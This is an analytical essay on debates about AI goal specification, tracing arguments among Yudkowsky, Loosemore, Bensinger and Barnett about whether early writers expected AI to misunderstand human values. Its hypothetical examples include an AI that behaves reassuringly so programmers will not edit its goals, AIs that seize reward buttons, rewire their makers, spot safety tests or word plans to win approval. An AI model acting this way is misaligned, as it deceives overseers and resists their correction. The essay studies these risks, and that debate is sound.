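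Someone suggested deliberately leaving a tempting resource where the AI could easily take it, on the theory that a badly designed AI would do so before it learned that people objected. This might catch a clumsy AI, but not one that recognized the test. Neither Yudkowsky's example nor the post shows that every dangerous AI would pass through its clumsy stage unnoticed. Whether an AI does so depends on how quickly it improves and how thoroughly people test it.

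### An AI that has to ask first

If people can't rely on noticing the fault themselves, they might program the AI to check with them. In 2011 Yudkowsky called it a good idea for an AI to examine its own code for mistakes, but he repeated his warning that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore found this absurd, because an AI that had to check with its programmers before acting would have to ask them before rewiring their brains. In the 2015 version he accused Yudkowsky of a "bait-and-switch" that quietly put efficiency above every other goal.

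Loosemore and Yudkowsky were describing different instructions. Suppose, for illustration, that correcting the code would bring the programmers' satisfaction to 0.8 and rewiring the programmers would bring it to 1. An AI that maximizes satisfaction would choose the rewiring, even with no preference for efficiency. But suppose the AI must reject any plan the programmers have not approved in advance. It would then have to ask them about the rewiring, and they would say no. Loosemore was right that this rule would prevent the disaster as Yudkowsky described it.

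The programmers would still have to define "ask" and "approve". An AI that could describe its plan in many ways might choose the description most likely to be approved. A LessWrong reader replied to Loosemore that the scenarios were only illustrations. The reader wrote that people could probably guard against any particular one but couldn't make an AI safe by thinking up exotic disasters.

A commenter in 2013 gave an example of a goal that refers to what someone means. The AI is told to prefer outcomes in which it understands what its maker means by "happy", and then to maximize that. It immediately rebuilds its maker to be easier to understand. This is one way to get such a goal wrong, and it doesn't prove that every attempt would fail. Another commenter thought it would still be much easier to make an AI care about its programmers' intentions than to write those intentions out in full.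 Bensinger had acknowledged this possibility in the post, though he said that code making an AI care about those intentions *perfectly* would already be a solution to Friendliness.

Someone else asked whether an AI had to care perfectly about what its users intended. If it cared approximately, and didn't improve too fast, people could use it to help build better-controlled successors. A later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, similarly argues that the aim should be AI that follows instructions safely, which allows for much more error, and that the most important motives are those that make an AI reject "rogue" options. The 2013 essay doesn't rule out this approach, because its warning that one slightly wrong criterion could be catastrophic applies to an AI that nobody will be able to correct later.

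### Many weak constraints

Loosemore thought his opponents went wrong because they imagined only one way of building a mind, which he called "Canonical Logical AI". Such a machine stores its knowledge as statements whose parts each stand for something in the world, and uses rules to draw conclusions from them. A separate system stores its goals in the same form, breaks them into subgoals and maximizes expected utility.

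Loosemore's alternative to logical AI was "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements keep adjusting to one another to satisfy weak constraints, any of which the others can override. A single element need not represent anything in particular. The system's motives would work the same way, so its goal would not be stated in a single line of code, where one error could ruin everything. Loosemore counted people as about seven billion working examples of swarm relaxation, and found none of a human-level logical AI.

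A simple sum shows the attraction, though Loosemore's system would not calculate an explicit score. Suppose a plan can gain at most 6 points for pleasure, loses 5 if people refuse it, and loses 4 if the programmers say they meant something else. The drip scores 6 − 5 − 4 = −3, while a free concert that gives a little pleasure and upsets nobody scores 2. With these penalties, the drip would outscore the concert only if pleasure could add more than 11 points.

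But someone or something has to set the constraints, and may set them badly. If the constraint about refusal responds to the sound of people refusing, the system can satisfy it by keeping them quiet. In the 2015 discussion, someone argued that every architecture has traps of this kind. A mind that worked like a congress, for example, might keep creating new voters who supported creating more voters. Spreading the goals over many constraints protects a system against one bad constraint, but not against a fault that many of them share.

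The seven billion examples show that minds like ours can be intelligent, but, as Bensinger had argued, people are not reliably safe when they have great power. Loosemore acknowledged that nobody had yet built a whole AGI out of swarm relaxation, so his claim that such systems would be "inherently stable" was a prediction. He admitted in the discussion of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that he had not described these systems in enough detail to settle the matter.

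His prediction that a logical AI would turn itself into a swarm has a further problem. An AI that knows its reasoning is unreliable has a good motive to improve it, whatever its goals are. It might well adopt a design that lets it take more account of context and make fewer errors. But it has no such motive to adopt a design that makes it give more weight to its makers' wishes, unless its present goals already give them some weight.

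### Does an AGI have to have a fixed utility function?

The essay assumes that a superintelligent AI would still be governed by the utility function its programmers wrote. Loosemore and several others doubted that an AGI would have such a function. One commenter pointed out that a computer emulation of a human brain would count as an AI and would respond to requests as people do.

Another commenter thought that training would produce goals nobody had written down. Trainers intend an AI to do what they want, and the literal way for it to maximize its reward is to seize the reward button, but an imperfect learning process might give it some third goal. The commenter guessed that a young AI would learn to equate reward with doing what people want, and would then build so much on this idea that it never seriously considered seizing the button. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stuck in a way obvious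 to a human would not stay stuck after becoming smarter than that human.

Two other participants discussed a simpler case, in which people reward a robot for writing prime numbers on a blackboard. One argued that the robot contains two procedures, one that trains a model to predict rewards correctly and another that picks the action the model scores highest. If the model has learned to score primes, the robot will write primes. It might also write a request that nobody push its arm against the reward button, since that would retrain it to pursue something else. The other participant expected the robot to press the button eventually as it explored, and then to learn that pressing it was better than writing primes.

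They didn't settle this, but either way, we can't tell from the trainers' stated objective what goal the robot will end up with. This weakens the assumption that a superintelligence will pursue whatever its programmers wrote at the start. It doesn't make the superintelligence safe, because a goal that training produces by accident could be worse than the one the programmers wrote.

In 2015 a defender of MIRI's view argued that every AI has some fixed value, because if it can change its mind about what to value, the process by which it does so is its real value. A critic objected that this is not what "goal" means. When a paperclip-making program crashes, the crash follows inevitably from its code, but nobody says that crashing was its goal.

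The critic's objection matters because the 2013 essay's argument depends on the ordinary meaning of "fixed goal." If the term just means whatever process controls the AI's behavior, then every program has a fixed goal, including one that grows more considerate as it learns about people. The conclusion that the AI won't care about its makers' regrets depends on the assumption that it judges every possible change by a standard that learning can't alter. Some machines would work like that, and the essay explains well why understanding people would not make them kind, but it doesn't show that an AGI has to be one of them.

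## Did the early writers expect AI to misunderstand human values?

The early writers expected an immature AI to misunderstand people and a superintelligent one to understand them very well. They also thought programmers would struggle to state what people value in a form a machine could use. Readers began arguing in earnest about these early texts in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant. Some thought this refuted the texts. MIRI's defenders answered that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about human values.

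### What Barnett claimed

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thought both accounts left something out. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), which he posted on LessWrong that October, he agreed that nobody at MIRI had thought the problem was merely to get an AI to understand human values, and that people there had generally expected making it care to be an extra difficulty. But he remembered them emphasizing another problem, which they called value identification or value specification. Solving it means producing a function that rates how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would.

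An account of human values could exist in several places:

- **In an AI's beliefs.** The AI can use it to predict people, but it might lie about what it knows or say nothing.
- **In a form people can consult.** They can describe an outcome, get a verdict, and build that verdict into another machine.
- **In an AI's goals.** The AI acts to bring about outcomes that score well.

Barnett's claim was about a function that people could consult to judge how good or bad an outcome would be. The owner of the Outcome Pump needed one, because it would have rated the explosion as terrible before they pressed Enter. Barnett thought MIRI had expected such a function to be hard to produce, and that GPT-4 came close to providing it for outcomes described in text. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about maximizing human value, and he told commenters that getting an AI to care was still an unsolved problem.

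### Prediction and preference

In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He distinguished an AI's predictive model from its preferences, and said MIRI had always been talking about getting things into the preferences. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because a complicated target is harder to put into an AI's preferences than a single bit of information is. He compared the help a good predictive model would give to the help low-friction ball bearings would give someone building a perpetual motion machine.

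The 1997 date applies only to prediction. Yudkowsky later said that in 1997 he still believed any superintelligence would do what was right, so he can't yet have thought that shaping its preferences was the hard part.

Barnett replied that he had never said MIRI expected superintelligences to misunderstand people. He complained that Yudkowsky, Bensinger and MIRI's Nate Soares had answered a claim he had explicitly rejected, and that readers had upvoted them for it. The original version of his post already distinguished between an AI that passively knows right from wrong and one that visibly tells people, but he added one of his clearest explanations of the difference only after they replied. A year later he stood by the post but said he had been careless with his language.

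A commenter tried to state the disagreement more simply. The commenter argued that if human values are complex, programmers won't put them into an AI by luck, but that with GPT-4 they could write a very short instruction telling the AI to ask the language model what is good. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary of his side.

Someone objected that an instruction to "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" would be just as short. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and know little about its situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI itself. The objection does show that programmers could always have given a machine a short instruction for finding out what people value, by telling it to ask someone. They would still have had to make it want to ask and to act on the answer.

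### The passages in dispute

Most of Barnett's evidence comes from 2016 and 2017, several years after Bensinger's essay. Bensinger went through much of this evidence passage by passage, mostly showing that the AI in each example understands people. That is a good answer to those who say MIRI predicted misunderstanding, but it often doesn't address Barnett's claim about specification.

In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky described programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. When it proposes giving people heroin, they add a penalty for administering drugs, so it plans to make people's brains produce more of their own opiates. The AI then works out that the programmers wouldn't want this, and it behaves reassuringly so that they won't edit its goals. Bensinger pointed out that this AI speaks English and understands its makers' psychology. The story is also an example of programmers writing the wrong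 utility function, which is what Barnett had cited it for.

The same thing happened with a 2017 talk by Soares, who used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things he cared about. Bensinger answered that the broom has the wrong goal, not the wrong beliefs. He said MIRI used the example because it is surprisingly hard to define even a small task so that an AI can maximize success at it without doing serious damage. He conceded that the example might not be very useful, given how people had taken it.

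Soares wrote in a 2016 paper on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett thought GPT-4 was already fairly good at this. Bensinger had a stronger reply here. He said Soares meant something more like opening up an AI, finding the part of its world-model that represents a person's preferences, and connecting that part to its goals in a way that would survive changes in how the AI pictures the world.

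The paper illustrates the difficulty with an AI that wants diamonds. Its programmers define diamonds in terms of the carbon atoms in its model of physics. The AI then learns that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and its new model no longer has carbon atoms among its basic parts. If it can't find carbon in the new model, it becomes indifferent between nearly all outcomes and acts only on the tiny chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. Asking a language model for its opinion of an outcome does not solve this problem.

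Bensinger and Barnett both quoted the same passage from MIRI's technical agenda, which says that a system intelligent enough to figure out the intended goals is not sufficient, because someone must also build it to pursue them. Barnett also quoted a later part, which calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form and proposes that the AI learn them instead. The agenda therefore supports Bensinger on whether an AI could understand the intended goals, and Barnett on the difficulty of specifying them.

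After Barnett explained what he meant by an explicit function, Bensinger said he now saw the difference, but didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. Barnett replied with a page he assumed Yudkowsky had written for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The page describes a hypothetical function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value. According to the page, such a function "probably solves the whole problem", since a superintelligence would be good at working out the state of the universe.

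That sentence is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's denial. It describes a more demanding function than Barnett's, as he acknowledged, because it must return what people truly value "in all its glory" and not just the judgments an ordinary person would make. Another commenter thought MIRI had always required this higher standard, citing Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. Barnett asked why its writers had then chosen examples like the broom, where ordinary common sense would be enough. He read the 2007 essay on wishes as being about judgments already in the wisher's brain. That seems right, since Yudkowsky says there that a finite description would cover "all the judgments you would make".

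One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had rejected simple formulas for human values, but had also traced those values to evolution, and so to the human genome. The reader said GPT-4 was about a thousand times the size of the genome. On that view, it should not be surprising that such a large model could represent human values, though it would be surprising if a very small one could.

### When the AI would understand

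One critic in the thread made a claim that Barnett had avoided. The critic said everyone agreed that MIRI expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that the dispute was about what an AI would understand before that point. According to the critic, Yudkowsky clearly thought a major part of the problem was that AIs would not grasp human concepts until they were superintelligent or very nearly so.

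Barnett found a 2010 comment that gives this some support. Someone wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Barnett suggested that MIRI's writers had expected machines to understand language only just before AGI, too late for that understanding to help with alignment. Bensinger had already conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not foresee language abilities like GPT-4's arriving so early.

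MIRI's defenders in the thread said that expecting slow progress in language does not show that Yudkowsky saw language as a major part of alignment. One doubted that he would have felt much relief in 2008 if someone had told him about the coming progress in language. Another reader noted that the 2010 comment was about speed. Its author had compared AI to chess computers, which took a few decades to go from playing legal games to beating grandmasters, and expected a similar or shorter gap between understanding English and controlling the Earth.

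The comment is not enough to show what Yudkowsky thought about alignment. But the point at which an AI first understands people matters to Bensinger's 2013 version of the argument, because he stressed that programmers would have to write the seed AI's goals before any machine could explain those goals to them.

### A genie that cares too much

Barnett also disputed how people read Bensinger's essay. He thought Bensinger was warning about an AI that cares *too much* about the utility function its programmers gave it, and maximizes that function exactly, against their intentions. He denied that the genie in the essay knows what a person wants and disobeys because it doesn't care what they asked for. A commenter replied that if Barnett's reading was right, "the title was pretty misleading". The commenter also thought the essay assumed a utility function written by hand, and so didn't apply to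 many other kinds of AI.

Barnett's reading fits the later part of the essay, where the seed's imperfect utility function still governs the superintelligence. The title is accurate there too, since an AI that "cares too much" about its utility function as coded can also be one that "doesn't care" what its programmers were trying to write.

But the essay opens with a narrator making a wish to a genie that already exists. Bensinger wrote that a real wish machine would respond in whatever way suited its own values, if it listened at all. That genie may well ignore a request because it doesn't care what the person asked for, which is the reading Barnett rejected. Readers therefore had some reason, besides the title, to picture a disobedient servant. In the thread, Bensinger said he thought he had come up with the phrase, though not the idea, but he didn't say how readers should interpret it.

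### Yudkowsky's note of 2024

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He called that claim obviously false and wrote that the essay's example is "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". He said the essay's point was the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of the shortest program that could reproduce them. That complexity bears on what someone must get a superintelligence to *want*.

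The note is right that the Outcome Pump, which has no mind, cannot show what an AI would understand. But readers had good reason to connect the essay with AI, since Yudkowsky compared a powerful AI to one of its unsafe genies in a discussion the month after it appeared. A reviewer of Barnett's post objected that the note reduced a rich parable to one technical point. The reviewer also argued that someone who read the old essays in 2024 would know what they said better than someone who remembered them from 2008.

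Barnett wasn't sure whether the note was aimed at him, but he answered it in the comments below the essay. He asked why Yudkowsky had brought up the complexity of values if it had nothing to do with the difficulty of making an AI care. If programmers had a reliable function for rating outcomes, he argued, they would only need to get an AI to care about "this function", which is easy to refer to, rather than about something enormously complicated. He quoted another Arbital page, which says that building a nice AI is hard because niceness "requires a lot of work to specify".

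Yudkowsky replied that a function has to take some physical form before an AI can care about it. If that form is a person pressing a button, the AI may take control of the button, as in his earlier examples. He thought even a perfect function would not be enough, because nobody knew how to make an AI care about any particular thing.

Yudkowsky also objected to Barnett's use of "outer alignment", which means choosing the right objective, as opposed to "inner alignment", which means getting an AI to adopt it. Someone else had invented the distinction years after the essay, and Yudkowsky called it "both ahistorical and unYudkowskian". He wrote that the essay was meant to illustrate that people can't say what they want by "putting crisp physical predicates on reality". Barnett later said he had used the term only to describe the problem in the essay, regardless of what Yudkowsky had called it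 in 2007. Yudkowsky's own description is a claim about specification, so he and Barnett were closer about what the essay is about than either of them sounded.

Another reader argued that complexity matters for a different reason. Programmers don't know how to control the process that gives an AI its values, and complicated values are unlikely to come out of that process by chance. Someone replied that the same is true of quite simple values. If it takes only 30 yes-or-no choices to specify a set of values, random choices will produce that set about once in a billion tries. In this version of the argument, the main problem is the lack of control, and complexity only makes it worse.

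Later writing from Yudkowsky's side still emphasizes preferences. *If AIs are trained on human data*, from the online material for his and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows that an AI might have convenient internal labels for human concepts and that these might become tangled up with whatever drives it. But it says that "Caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target," and denies that a jumble of English words would give a superintelligence good drives.

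In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that critics who accused them of work that would destroy the world offered no standard argument and "no single text" to answer. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay responded that Yudkowsky had, in his old blog essays, anticipated their demand for empirical evidence.

### What the early texts support

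Some passages support the view that the early writers expected AI to misunderstand people. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a genie that "recognizes only precise specifications", and Yudkowsky made a careless remark in 2007 about an AI that "did not already know what we wanted". The golem that polishes a dish away is weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky brought it up while complaining about such stories. The clearest passages are about young AIs. The AI in the 2001 dialogue misreads the word "love", and Bensinger's seed AI can't tell what "Friendliness" refers to. None of these passages shows that the writers expected a superintelligence to remain confused.

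There is explicit evidence, starting in 2001, that the early writers considered an AI that understands what its makers meant and doesn't care. In an example from that year, an AI answers "So what?" when its programmer says he meant something else. In 2006 Yudkowsky agreed with Hibbard that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smiling human, and in 2010 the institute warned about AIs that would imitate benevolence. MIRI's defenders therefore did not invent this reading in 2023 to escape an embarrassing prediction.

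Much of the writing from 2007 to 2012 is about the claim that people cannot specify what they value, including the essay on wishes, *Magical Categories* and the chapter that tests moral theories on a genie. One of the best passages for Barnett's case, which his post doesn't mention, is from 2012. In it, Yudkowsky listed the "magical" parts of Karnofsky's tool AI, the ones nobody had explained how to build, and included a function for understanding what the user wants. This is close to the explicit function that Barnett said MIRI had expected to be hard. Yudkowsky also listed three other missing parts, so he wasn't presenting this one as the main problem.

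The early texts disagree about when an AI would learn what people value. Barnett's guess that MIRI expected AI to learn this too late fits the 2013 essay well. But in 2001 Yudkowsky thought AI researchers would have to build machines that could learn such things before any machine was intelligent enough to need Friendliness.
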